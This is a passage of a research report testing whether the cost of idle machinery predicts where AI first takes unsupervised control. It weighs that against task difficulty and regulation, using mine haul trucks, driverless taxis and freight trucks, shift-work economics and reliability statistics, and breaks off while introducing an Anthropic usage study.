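# Does the cost of idle machinery predict where AI takes over control first?

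## What is being predicted, and how "first" is measured

Autonomous control means a system chooses and carries out actions in normal operation, with no person approving each one or standing by at the machine. Some heavy machinery has worked this way for years. In 2016, Rio Tinto had 73 driverless trucks hauling iron ore around the clock at four Australian mines, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mining 24 Hours a Day with Robots* (2016). Hauling freight on highways is a similar job, but on most public roads a person still drives the truck. Trucking Dive reported that Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, had only five driverless trucks regularly delivering customers' freight in late 2025. Its competitor Kodiak had yet to start a driverless long-haul service in September 2026. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that month that the company had completed 93% of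 its safety case, the structured argument that its trucks are safe enough to run.

One explanation for the difference is that autonomous control arrives first where expensive equipment loses money whenever it waits for an operator. This report tests that claim. If it is right, a company's accounts would predict where people hand over control better than any study of which tasks AI can do easily. The order matters for safety because loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, is more likely to begin where people have already handed over control.

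No economist appears to have stated the whole claim. Its parts come from studies of why firms leave machinery idle, models of how automation affects the return on capital, and advice from consultants and vendors to machine owners. Arthur D. Little, a consultancy, comes closest, describing "high-utilization use cases in high-labor-cost countries" as the perfect application for autonomous machines, with warehouse forklifts and golf course mowers as examples. ASI (2026), which sells autonomy systems for off-road vehicles, warns buyers that operations with low utilisation or seasonal demand often struggle to justify the investment.

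Both rules favour busy machines, so they are compatible with a claim about idle ones only if "idle" is defined narrowly. The hours that count are those when there is work to do but the machine waits because nobody is there to run it. A combine harvester stands still for most of the year because there is nothing to harvest, and removing its driver would not give it more grain to cut. Purdue University (2026) modelled driverless machinery on commercial grain farms and found that it generally could not yet compete on cost, because higher capital costs and recurring technology fees offset the savings on labour.

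### From advice to unsupervised action

Engineers have graded automation in steps for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. This report uses three levels. At the first, a system gives advice that a person then acts on, as when plant software recommends a temperature and an operator sets it. At the second, the system acts under supervision, with a person watching closely enough to approve its actions or take over. At the third, it acts unsupervised within an operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which it is allowed to run by itself. Only the third level counts as autonomous control here.

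The operating domain can be small. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A driverless taxi confined to one city therefore qualifies, as does a truck confined to one mine. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that driverless taxis already operate commercially in more than 20 cities, but that a car that could drive itself anywhere is not in sight.

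Deciding whether a person is "supervising" is harder. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, classifies a system by the roles its design assigns to the person and the automation, regardless of what people do in practice. A car does not become autonomous because its driver stops watching the road and, by the same reasoning, neither does a plant whose operator accepts every recommendation unread. For loss of control, however, such a plant may differ little from an autonomous one.

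Remote staff raise a similar problem. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that SAE separates remote assistance, where a person can tell a stuck vehicle where to go but leaves the driving to it, from remote driving, where a person takes over the whole driving task. A machine can therefore be under autonomous control while it receives remote assistance, but not while a human operator drives it from elsewhere.

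Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea to software. They name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer level is autonomous control in the sense above. The approver level is a borderline case, because the agent asks permission only in specified risky situations. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run alone on a narrow job. If autonomy simply followed capability, task difficulty would determine where AI takes control first, and the cost of idle machinery would not help predict it.

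The kind of software also matters. Older automation follows rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set level. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, class such condition-action systems as reactive, and note that a purely reactive system can act only in situations its designers fully considered beforehand. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, so it can handle cases that nobody listed but can also fail in ways nobody foresaw. A general-purpose AI agent, usually a large language model with access to tools, takes a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. Lassiter and Bent found no accepted definition of "agent" even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process.

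Any of these can hold autonomous control, and the historical record mixes them. The early driverless haul trucks relied heavily on surveyed routes and fixed rules. They are good evidence of when an owner was willing to remove the operator, but much weaker evidence of how owners will treat a system whose behaviour no engineer wrote. The newer systems also bring their own costs, and *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of learned control in industry, reports that high system cost remains a barrier to wider use of advanced autonomy.

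### The cost terms

The examples in the table use invented figures for a single haul truck. It costs $5 million, lasts ten years, and has four operators on its roster who each cost $150,000 a year.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital charge | The yearly cost of owning an asset: depreciation plus the return its owners require | $500,000 + 8% of $5 million = $900,000 |
| Capital intensity, per operator | The value of equipment for each operator on shift | $5 million, since one person drives at a time |
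| Capital intensity, as a cost share | Capital's share of the combined cost of capital and labour | $900,000 of $1.5 million = 60% |
| Utilisation | Hours of productive work divided by the hours in the period | 6,000 of 8,760 hours = 68% |
| Utilisation gap | The extra hours an asset could run if it needed no operator | 700 hours a year now lost to breaks and shift changes |
| Labour saving | The operator cost that autonomy removes, net of new remote supervisors and technicians | $600,000 − $250,000 = $350,000 |
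| Task difficulty | How hard the task is for current AI, whether or not anyone has automated it | Help needed every 100 miles in a city, every 1,000 on a highway: the city is ten times harder |

Economists usually use "capital intensity" to mean something close to capital per operator. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) defines it as the capital stock divided by the labour force. In its model, further automation raises the return on capital as long as it still raises output, but this result applies to a whole economy and doesn't rank individual machines.

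The claim depends on a machine being both expensive and often idle, and many machines are only one of these. Suppose a road tractor costs $150,000 and lasts five years. With one driver, it may stand still for two-thirds of the year, but at the same 8% return each idle hour wastes about $5 of capital, compared with roughly $100 for the haul truck.

A firm can use its capital more by running it for longer or by running it harder (Betancourt, *Capital Utilization*, 2018). The table's definition of utilisation covers only the first. In *A preliminary view of capital utilization* (2012), Betancourt separates unintended idleness, which comes from breakdowns or weak demand, from intended idleness, and notes that most businesses run a single shift. Weather, daylight and the timing of demand explain much intended idleness in farming and services, but not in most of manufacturing, where much of the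 equipment still stands idle much of the time. An autonomous system can recover only the hours lost for lack of an operator, so the utilisation gap is nearly always smaller than the idle time.

Two current cases show how much the figures can vary. Aurora (2025) told investors that its busiest driverless truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, and that its trucks could drive twice the industry's average annual mileage. At 60 miles an hour, 18,000 miles takes about 300 hours, or about 42% of the month, so even that truck stood still more than half the time. Vehicles can also move without doing productive work. Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, carries no passenger for nearly half the miles it drives in California.

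Task difficulty is the term most easily misused, because people tend to call a task easy once a machine does it. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes highway freight as a job that looks straightforward to automate, mostly driving along a known route, and then recounts about ten years of delay. The task may have been harder than it looked, or something else may have held it back, and calling it hard because automation came late would assume the first explanation.

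### Dating the arrival

The simplest way to measure where autonomous control came first is by the date of the first commercial run without supervision. By that measure, it came first to mines, then to taxis, then to road freight. Caterpillar (2018) dates its first six commercial driverless haul trucks to 2013, and at least one other manufacturer had fielded them earlier. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Aurora began driverless freight deliveries in 2025, but the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer on board because of concern over prototype parts, as Trucking Dive reported. Transport Topics, in *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, put the launch with nobody in the cab in 2026. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reported that the newer trucks entered service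 that July. Control doesn't count as autonomous if a person is standing by at the machine, so 2026 is the better date for freight.

Ranking by the share of a fleet's hours that are driverless can reverse the order of the first two, mine haulage and taxis. Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage Fleets in Australia* (2026), an anonymous blog whose figures are best treated as rough, puts that share at over 60% of haulage hours in most large Australian iron ore pits. A company set up to run driverless taxis will be close to 100% from its first day of business, so taxis come out ahead, mostly because of which fleets are in the sample.

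Mines lead again, by an uncertain margin, when measured by the driverless share of all the industry's machines. Mining Technology, using figures from the research firm GlobalData, counted 3,832 driverless haul trucks in July 2025. Minermundo's *Autonomous Haulage Update* (2026) estimates that the world has about 50,000 haul trucks, which would make the driverless share nearly 8%. The same blog post counts 1,200 to 1,500 driverless trucks, or 2 to 3%. Even the lower share is far above that of taxis. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, while the world has millions of taxis and ride-hailing cars.

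Raw vehicle counts are an unreliable measure of which industry is first. Waymo's 4,000 cars and GlobalData's 3,832 trucks are nearly equal, but Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. Skillings reports that EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 autonomous mining trucks, and Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, gives another supplier's total. Together they exceed 4,900, close to the 5,000 or so that GlobalData expected to be in operation worldwide at the end of 2030. But shipments include trucks not yet at work and trucks already retired, so suppliers' totals don't show how many are operating.

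Output is no better as a common measure, because road operators count miles and mines count tonnes, and there is no sensible way to convert one into the other. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles a quarter. At that rate, its cars take less than a day to cover 440,000 miles, which Paxton gives as Aurora's total up to June 2026. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that the 78 converted trucks at Australia's Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes.

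The choice of measure also affects which explanation the evidence seems to support. A first commercial run shows that the technology can do the job somewhere, perhaps at a loss, so its date depends largely on task difficulty. Wide use shows that owners find the technology worth paying for and that nobody stops them from using it. Hours worked across an industry would be the fairest measure for a claim about idle capital, because hours can be compared between mines and highways. Few industries publish them, so the nearest substitute is usually the share of machines under AI control.

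### Three explanations for the order

Under the cost explanation, AI takes over control first where it saves the most money by keeping expensive machines running for more hours and reducing spending on operators' wages. Under the difficulty explanation, it takes over first where it can already do the task reliably, whatever the machine costs. Under the third explanation, the order depends on the consequences of failure, the rules that apply, and whether an organisation can rearrange its work around the system.

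An open-pit mine fits all three explanations, because its trucks are expensive, its roads are closed to the public, and one owner controls both the site and the way people work on it. The contrast between mines and highways therefore does little to support the cost explanation in particular. A better test would compare similar tasks with different costs, or tasks with similar costs under different rules. Taxis fit two of the explanations poorly. A taxi is not obviously more expensive than a highway truck, and city traffic looks harder than a motorway, yet driverless taxis entered commercial service years before driverless freight trucks and now far outnumber them.

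## The case that cost structure sets the order

The best argument for the cost explanation comes from a small branch of economics that studies why firms leave machines idle. In *The (Normal) Rate of Capacity Utilization at the Firm Level*, Nikiforos (2012) traces the question to the nineteenth century, when Alfred Marshall wrote that a capitalist loses money for every hour the machinery lies idle and proposed shift work as the remedy. Karl Marx had already noticed that longer hours raise profits even if overtime costs more than normal working time, but only up to a point.

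Later economists mostly treated a plant's working hours as a technical matter, determined by what the plant made. *The Utilization of Capital in Developing Countries* (Winston, 1984) credits Robin Marris with overturning this view in 1964, after extensive interviews with British plant managers. The managers chose their plants' hours by weighing cheaper capital against more expensive labour. Running a plant longer spreads the cost of its equipment over more output, but the owner has to pay people extra to work at night.

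Winston illustrates the choice with a bicycle plant that works 40 hours a week next door to a textile mill that never stops. The bicycle plant closes at four in the afternoon. It could stay open later, but it has many workers and little equipment, so a night shift would add more to the wage bill than it saved on machines. World Bank figures that Winston cites also suggest that technology doesn't dictate operating hours, since hours varied as much between countries within one industry as between industries within one country.

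The cost explanation applies this reasoning to automation. A company may keep a machine's operator because removing the operator would not be profitable, even where the technology could do the job.

### When a second shift pays

Betancourt (1981), in *Cost minimization*, a chapter from a book written with Christopher Clague, uses a simple model in which a firm chooses the number of shifts before it builds the plant. Daily output is the same whatever number it chooses, so the firm only has to compare costs.

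Suppose the firm could make its daily output in one shift. Call the total daily cost of capital and labour 1, of which capital is a share θ and wages are the remaining 1 − θ. If the firm plans for two shifts instead, it needs half as many machines, because each one works twice as long, so capital costs θ/2. Assume also fixed proportions, meaning that a machine needs the same crew at any hour. Half the workers then come by day, at a cost of (1 − θ)/2. The other half come at night and earn a premium of α, so they cost (1 − θ)(1 + α)/2. The sum is the cost of two shifts relative to one:

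θ/2 + (1 − θ)(1 + α/2)

Two shifts are cheaper when this is less than 1, that is, when θ is greater than α/(1 + α). If night work costs 50% more, a second shift saves money when capital makes up more than a third of costs. Shapiro (1996), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, puts the premium in American manufacturing at 25% or more. At 25%, the threshold falls to a fifth.

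*Empirical implementation* (Betancourt 2012) lists four major determinants of shift work. This formula covers two of them, capital intensity and the night premium, but leaves out economies of scale and the ease of substituting machines for workers. Nikiforos derives the same expression with an extra factor for scale, since a half-sized plant may be less efficient than a full-sized one. If the smaller plant makes each unit 10% more expensive, the threshold at a 50% night premium rises from 33% to about 45%.

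Substitution works in the other direction. A machine that runs for two shifts costs less per hour, so a firm planning two shifts tends to buy more machinery and hire fewer people. Clague (1975), in *The Theory of Capital Utilization and the Putty-Rubber Production Function*, calculated the size of this effect at a 50% night premium. The table compares two of Clague's cases with the fixed-proportions formula. Figures below 1 mean two shifts are cheaper than one.

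| Capital's share of one-shift cost | Fixed proportions | Clague: substitution hard | Clague: substitution easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.175 | 1.163 | 1.122 |
| 20% | 1.100 | 1.079 | 1.011 |
| 30% | 1.025 | 0.997 | 0.915 |
| 40% | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.832 |

In both of Clague's cases, the firm can choose its mix of machines and workers only before it builds the plant. The threshold drops from a third to just under 30% when substitution between them is hard, and to a little over 20% when it is easy. A larger capital share of costs still gives the firm a stronger reason to keep the machines running.

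Operating hours fit this pattern. In Shapiro's data for 1974 to 1992, American petroleum plants averaged 157 of the week's 168 hours, paper plants 138 and chemical plants 132. Furniture factories averaged 50 hours and clothing factories 45. Some of the difference is technical, because a refinery is expensive to stop and restart. But Foss (1985), in *Changing utilization of fixed capital*, found that hours also lengthened as production became more capital-intensive. American manufacturing plants operated about 25% more hours a week in 1976 than in 1929, even though refineries and steelworks ran around the clock throughout the period and could not increase their hours.

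Foss's account of computers is perhaps the cleanest example. Offices ran their large early computers for very long hours because the machines cost so much. Small computers weakened the incentive to run them so long, and perhaps removed it. The work was no harder to do at night than before, but an idle computer no longer wasted much money.

### Removing the night crew

Clague also considered firms that can reduce the night crew after building the plant. Under one common assumption about how machines and workers combine, a firm could always cut the cost of running at night to almost nothing by keeping only a few workers, or even one. Clague called this an "absurd conclusion" and avoided it by requiring a minimum crew. Autonomous control removes that minimum, so running at night for almost nothing becomes realistic.

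According to Production Machining's *Filling Bins While the Building is Empty*, a main reason for developing unattended machining in the late 1980s and early 1990s was to recover the lost third shift, when machines would otherwise sit idle. Michigan Public (2011) visited a shop where the last worker turned off the lights at 5:30 p.m. and left the machines running. The worker said it was "almost like having a night shift crew without having one". If a machine stopped, a colleague could diagnose the fault and reload the program from anywhere with an internet connection, but somebody still had to come in and press start.

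Like the early driverless haul trucks, these machines follow fixed instructions, so they are weak evidence about learned controllers. They do support the theory in one respect. Foss observed that small firms' owners tend not to run late shifts because they value their leisure, and that a shortage of managers often limits a small firm's hours. A machine that runs unattended avoids both problems. However, unattended operation has spread less than this logic would suggest. TWI's *What is and why operate a lights out factory* reports that relatively few factories have become fully unmanned, despite the potential benefits.

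The shift-work formula also complicates the simple claim that the most capital-intensive operations will automate first. Suppose software could replace the whole night crew for free. A firm that would otherwise run one shift can now build half the plant, employ half the workers by day and run the machines unstaffed at night. Its costs fall by half, whatever its capital share. A firm that would otherwise run two shifts already has the smaller plant, so it saves only the night wages, (1 − θ)(1 + α)/2. At a 50% night premium, that is 45% of the one-shift cost if capital's share is 40%, but only 15% if capital's share is 80%.

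The proportional saving from an unmanned night shift therefore never rises with capital's share of costs, and it falls once that share is high enough to make night work profitable. Shapiro's data suggest that the saving is even smaller at plants above that level, because late shifts appear to be lightly staffed in the industries with the longest hours.

The cost explanation can still hold because owners pay for autonomy in dollars per machine. Sensors, software and remote support may cost about as much for a small machine as for a very large one. A small percentage saved on a very expensive machine can therefore cover that cost even when a large percentage saved on a cheap machine cannot.

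### The yearly gain from autonomy

For a single machine, the comparison comes down to four terms:

Yearly gain = labour saving + value of extra hours − cost of the autonomy system − added expected losses

The cost of the autonomy system includes its purchase price, spread over its life, and any yearly fees. Added expected losses are the extra accidents and stoppages autonomy causes in an average year, multiplied by the cost of each. This term is negative if the system is safer than the operator it replaces.

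The value of extra hours depends on whether the owner has a use for more output. If output is fixed, longer hours let the owner do the same work with fewer machines. The saving per existing machine is then:

Capital charge × (1 − old hours/new hours)

If the machine is the bottleneck and the owner could sell more output, each extra hour it runs earns a margin, which is the revenue from that hour minus the fuel, materials and other costs of producing it. The value of the extra running time is the number of extra hours multiplied by this margin.

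The invented haul truck from the previous section has an annual capital charge of $900,000 and runs 6,000 hours a year, and autonomy would add 700 hours. If the mine's output is fixed, those extra hours are worth about $94,000. If the truck is the mine's bottleneck and each hour earns a margin of $400, they are worth $280,000. The labour saving is $350,000 in both cases. If the system costs $150,000 a year and adds $50,000 in expected losses, the owner gains $244,000 a year with fixed output and $430,000 at a bottleneck.

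Even for a truck this expensive, the labour saving is worth more than the recovered hours, unless those hours earn a margin above $500 each. Costs could therefore explain where AI takes over first even if the cost of idle machinery does not.

Taxis are a clearer case. In *Fully automated vehicles*, Wadud (2017) compared the yearly cost of owning private cars, taxis and three types of lorry in Britain, assuming that the vehicles with the largest cost advantage would probably go driverless first. Commercial vehicles gained most, because automation could remove much of the cost of their drivers. Wadud put a taxi's driver costs at £22,500 a year and its depreciation at 18% of its price. On those figures, the driver costs more than the depreciation of any taxi priced below £125,000. If cost savings explain why driverless taxis came early, most of those savings came from drivers' wages.

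The formula also depends on how machines wear out. Nikiforos follows Marris, and Betancourt and Clague, in assuming that depreciation stays the same however many hours a machine runs. If the haul truck instead wears out strictly by the hour, extra use shortens its life, and the owner saves only on the return the capital must earn. The value of the extra hours then falls from $94,000 to about $42,000. Most machines probably fall between these two cases. Wadud, for example, assumed that taxis cover three to four times the distance of private cars but lose value only 20% faster.

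Other economic models of automation leave out working hours. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, firms switch a task from workers to capital as soon as a machine can do it, provided that capital is cheaper. Firms in this model therefore automate tasks in the order they become automatable, however large or small the saving. The cost explanation adds something only if the size of the saving also affects which tasks firms automate first.

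### Price and idle hours together

A high price is a poor guide by itself, as two hypothetical machines show. The first has a capital charge of $1 million a year and already runs 80% of the time. The second has a capital charge of $100,000 a year and runs 30% of the time. Autonomy would raise both to 90%, with output held fixed.

Nine of the expensive machines running at 80% do the same work as eight running at 90%, so raising their use to 90% lets the owner do without one in nine and saves about $111,000 per original machine. Three of the cheap machines running at 30% do the work of one at 90%, so the owner can do without two in three and saves about $67,000 per original machine. An expensive machine costs ten times as much as a cheap one, but running it at 90% saves less than twice as much.

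| | Expensive machine | Cheap machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly capital charge | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Utilisation before and after | 80% → 90% | 30% → 90% |
| Utilisation gap, as a share of the year | 10% | 60% |
| Capital charge × utilisation gap | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly value of the extra hours | $111,000 | $67,000 |

According to the shift-work theory, owners of costly machines have already found it worthwhile to pay night wages, so they have fewer idle hours left to recover. The capital charge multiplied by the utilisation gap is therefore a better predictor than price of where AI takes over first. Dividing this product by the new utilisation gives the exact saving, so the product alone ranks machines correctly by saving whenever autonomy would bring them all to the same utilisation.

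On this measure, the best candidates are machines that are costly to leave idle but not so expensive that their owners already staff every shift. High wages enlarge this middle group. Winston's survey found that firms run their machines for fewer hours where wages are high, so places where operators are expensive also tend to have more idle machine hours. This supports the part of Arthur D. Little's advice that favours countries with high labour costs.

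The first of two qualifications is that one machine running three times as long cannot replace three machines if everybody needs them at the same time of day, such as eight in the morning.

The other is the cost of the autonomy system. If it costs $80,000 a year for either machine, the extra hours pay for it on the expensive machine but not on the cheap one. As autonomy systems get cheaper, a machine's idle hours matter more and its price matters less. Autonomy could therefore start with very expensive machines and later spread fastest among cheaper ones that stand idle for longer.

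### Slow replacement and costly failures

Under the same theory, owners of expensive machines also have reasons to wait. One is that such machines often last a long time. In *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry*, Mansfield (1965) modelled American railways by assuming that every innovation required new plant and equipment, much as adopting diesel engines meant replacing steam locomotives. If that holds for autonomy, a fleet with evenly spread ages takes five years to become half autonomous if its machines last ten years, and more than twelve if they last 25.

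Scrapping expensive machines early rarely makes sense. The money spent on an old haul truck is gone whether or not the truck keeps working. Replacing it early adds a new capital charge of $900,000 a year for a gain of $244,000, so unless the old truck sells for a good price, the owner will wait for it to wear out. A long life also reduces the capital charge. If the $5 million truck lasted 25 years instead of ten, its yearly charge would fall from $900,000 to $600,000, and each idle hour would waste less money.

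Conversion kits avoid most of this delay. The 78 driverless trucks at Roy Hill are conversions, and Mansfield conceded that some technical change on the railways may not have needed new capital. The date of adoption may therefore depend more on whether an owner can retrofit a machine than on the machine's price. A machine with electronic controls should be easier to convert than one with mechanical linkages, so the decision to adopt is technical as well as financial.

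Fixed output causes a further delay. Winston points out that the bicycle plant gains nothing by moving to two shifts if it still sells 400 bicycles a week, because half its equipment then stands unused all day. The owner saves money only as old machines wear out and don't need replacing, or sooner if somebody will buy them. A growing firm benefits at once, since it can meet new demand without buying more machines. During South Korea's rapid expansion in the 1960s, according to a study Winston cites, manufacturers got about half the increase in their capital services by running equipment for more hours. Other things equal, autonomy should therefore come earlier in growing industries than in stagnant ones.

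The risk of failure is the other reason to wait. In early unattended machining, tools sometimes broke during the night without anyone noticing, and Production Machining describes the "nasty surprises" that the first shift found in the morning. Later, monitoring systems that stop the machine when something goes wrong reduced the problem. Owners can tolerate losing a batch of parts, but perhaps not a machine worth several million dollars.

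This can quickly reverse the order of the two invented machines. If each costs about five and a half times its yearly capital charge, as the haul truck does, their prices are roughly $5.6 million and $560,000. If autonomy adds a 2% chance each year of destroying the machine, the expected loss on the expensive one is about $111,000 a year, which cancels the whole value of its extra hours. The expected loss on the cheaper one is about $11,000, which leaves $56,000 of that value.

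In this example the price of the machine doesn't affect the result, because the capital saving and the loss are both proportional to it. Only the utilisation gap matters. The extra hours justify an added 2% yearly chance of destruction for the machine that was already busy, and 12% for the one that was mostly idle. A labour saving would raise both figures, and would raise the cheaper machine's figure more if both machines saved the same wages. Owners of cheap, idle machines therefore have a financial reason to accept less reliable systems, at least when a failure would damage only the machine and not harm other people or the rest of the plant.

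### What would refute it

The most direct test is to take machines that do similar work under similar rules and rank them by capital charge multiplied by utilisation gap. If owners adopt autonomy in some other order, and the full yearly gain predicts that order no better, the cost explanation is wrong. The explanation would also be doubtful if a measure of task difficulty, made without looking at who had already automated, predicted the order just as well after allowing for the gain.

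One way to separate the effect of wages from that of idle capital is to compare two sites with the same machines and hourly pay, where one works only by day and the other around the clock. The day-only site has more idle hours to recover, while the round-the-clock site has more operators per machine to replace. If the day-only site adopts AI first, even though it has less to save on wages, idle capital probably matters. If the round-the-clock site usually goes first, owners are mainly trying to cut wages, so money would still explain the order but the cost of idle machinery would not.

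Operating hours after adoption are also evidence. An owner who removes the operator but runs the machine for no more hours than before, with no fewer machines, has gained nothing from the recovered hours. Interest rates are another check. If the return that owners require rose from 8% to 12%, the haul truck's capital charge would rise to $1.1 million and the value of its extra hours would rise from $94,000 to about $115,000. More expensive capital should therefore make autonomy more attractive for machines with large gaps, as long as the system itself doesn't take too much capital to install. If adoption never responds to such changes, the theory of idle capital describes owners' behavior poorly.

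The cost explanation becomes impossible to refute if researchers attribute every delay to a hidden cost. If a machine keeps its operator for ten years even though automating it looks profitable, they can suppose that the owner feared accidents and raise the estimate of expected losses until the gain disappears. To avoid this, they would have to fix the estimate before they look at which owners automated, using accident records or insurers' prices. Estimates of task difficulty must also be fixed in advance, but expected losses are probably harder to measure because the worst failures are too rare to leave much of a record.

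## The case that task difficulty sets the order

Many economists and AI researchers explain the order of automation by the difficulty of each task, not the price of machinery. In their view, a machine takes over a task once it can do it reliably, and cost affects only details such as which firms go first and how quickly the rest follow. If software costs far less than the person who does the job now, nearly every employer will want it, and the main obstacle is that it doesn't work well enough yet.

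### From routine tasks to exposure scores

The economic version of this view dates from 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as explicit rules. They classed truck driving as non-routine manual work, where they saw limited scope for computers to replace people.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that tasks people find hard are often easy for computers, and the reverse. A computer could play draughts as well as an adult but couldn't see and move about as well as a one-year-old. He argued that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. If he is right, AI should generally take over desk work before driving, and a forecaster who judges difficulty by how demanding a job feels will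 get the order wrong.

Economists later tried to score whole occupations. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked machine-learning researchers which of 70 occupations computers could take over, then used a statistical model to extend the answers to about 700. They gave truck drivers a high chance of being replaced and software developers a low one, but so far AI has taken over much more of the developers' work. After large language models arrived, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if such a model could at least halve the time it takes. All these scores predate 2025 and describe the technology of their day, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

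A high exposure score shows where a firm could use AI, but the firm may still decide against it. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) review this literature in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* and treat exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the loss of jobs as separate stages. The difficulty explanation must therefore also assume that firms adopt AI soon after it becomes reliable, or that their delays follow no pattern. If firms with more to save consistently adopt sooner, difficulty is only part of the explanation.

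### Results that a computer can check

A more recent argument is that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the result. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. For code, a program can run the tests and return a score within seconds, so the model can make a huge number of attempts. Nobody can score the choice of a new research direction that quickly.

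Tests published in November 2026 support the view that task difficulty sets the order in which AI takes over control. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had mostly used automatically scored tasks until then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates those measurements, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the results. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

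OpenAI's figures on its own research are less clear-cut. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A computer can test inference code too, at least for speed and correct output. Automatic checking may therefore help AI to learn a task without making it easy.

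Checking also matters after training, because an owner has less need for a person to watch an agent if tests catch most of its mistakes. Supporters of the difficulty explanation would say that tests made the task learnable, and supporters of the cost explanation could say that tests reduced the expected losses from removing the supervisor. Both explanations predict early autonomy in software, so this case alone cannot distinguish between them.

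### Why rare events dominate physical work

Much of the difficulty in physical work comes from rare events. A driverless truck may cover thousands of ordinary miles before it meets a mattress in its lane or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Its developer therefore has few examples to train on. Even if the truck handles each one correctly, it must drive for a very long time before the developer can show that it does so reliably.

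A short calculation gives an idea of how long. Suppose serious failures happen independently, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is:

e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below λ, the operator needs enough failure-free hours that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of running that long without a failure. That gives T ≈ 3/λ, or about three times the average interval between failures at that rate.

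The table applies this to a fleet of 73 trucks, the size of Rio Tinto's in 2016, and to a fleet of five, the number Aurora had regularly delivering freight in late 2025. Every truck is assumed to run 6,700 hours a year, the same as the invented haul truck with autonomy.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With 73 trucks | With 5 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 2 days | 5 weeks |
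| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 7 months | 9 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 6 years | 90 years |

A single failure during the test raises the required test time from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. A major software update arguably restarts the count, because the earlier hours were run on a different system.

Deaths are rare on public roads, so showing that self-driving vehicles are safer takes a lot of driving. American traffic causes roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven, and a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles do better. At their current rate, Waymo's taxis cover that distance in about 15 months. Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, less than 0.2% of that distance. Developers therefore also rely on simulation, the engineering arguments in a safety case, and rates of minor crashes, which are common enough to measure.

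Gorman (2026), who trains programmers, points out in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that going from 90% to 99% reliability is a tenfold improvement, because the failure rate falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. Gorman adds that each further tenfold improvement is about as hard as the one before. This is a rule of thumb from experience with high-integrity software, but it would explain why a convincing demonstration can come many years before a commercial service.

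A system needs more of these improvements if its failures have worse consequences. A coding agent that fails one attempt in ten can still be very useful if tests catch the failures, but a truck that crashed on one trip in ten would be useless. So the phrase "can do it reliably" combines two explanations, because the failure rate depends on the difficulty of the task and the rate people will accept depends on the consequences of failure.

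Owners can also make the task easier. Mine haulage follows surveyed roads closed to the public, while human operators still do most of the digging, where the rock breaks differently with each scoop.

### What business customers pay for

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct statistical evidence against the cost explanation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They studied firms that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. They matched each of one million exchanges from August 2025 to a task in O*NET, an American catalogue of the work done in each occupation. They compared the average cost of each kind of task with how often customers used Claude for it.

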